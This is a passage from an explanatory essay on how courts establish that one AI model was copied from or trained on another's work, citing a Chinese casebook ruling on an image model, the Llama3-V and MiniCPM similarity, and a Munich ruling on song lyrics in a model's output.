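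The evidence resembled an intrinsic fingerprint. According to *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook of technology cases from a Beijing government-and-party office for the rule of law, experts compared the images and the models. The images matched in style, small details and flaws, much as Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 had shared misreadings. The models were highly similar in structure, the data of their convolutional layers (which detect visual patterns) and other technical features.

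The court based its finding on more than similarity. Yiruike had been able to study Douyin's effect, and it said that another company had developed its model independently but produced no adequate records of the design, training data or tuning. The court awarded 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs, out of more than 5 million claimed. The casebook's account mentions no false-match rate or control models. The lack of records helped the court judge whether the model was developed independently, much as a statistical control would in a fingerprint test, so honest developers have a good reason to keep training logs.

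In a ruling against OpenAI, a Munich court compared song lyrics with the model's output and ruled out coincidence because the songs were long and complex, according to The Decoder. The case concerned lyrics in a model's training data, not descent between models, but the reasoning resembles the calculation for UTF's five-token response, where a longer match is harder to explain by chance. A court that accepts this reasoning still has to ask when the claimant chose the text, since a long match is weak evidence if the claimant took it from the suspect model's own answers.

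Proof that one model descends from another also has to lead to a legal remedy. Gloaguen and colleagues noted in 2025 that no precedent had established whether the restrictive licences of open models are enforceable.
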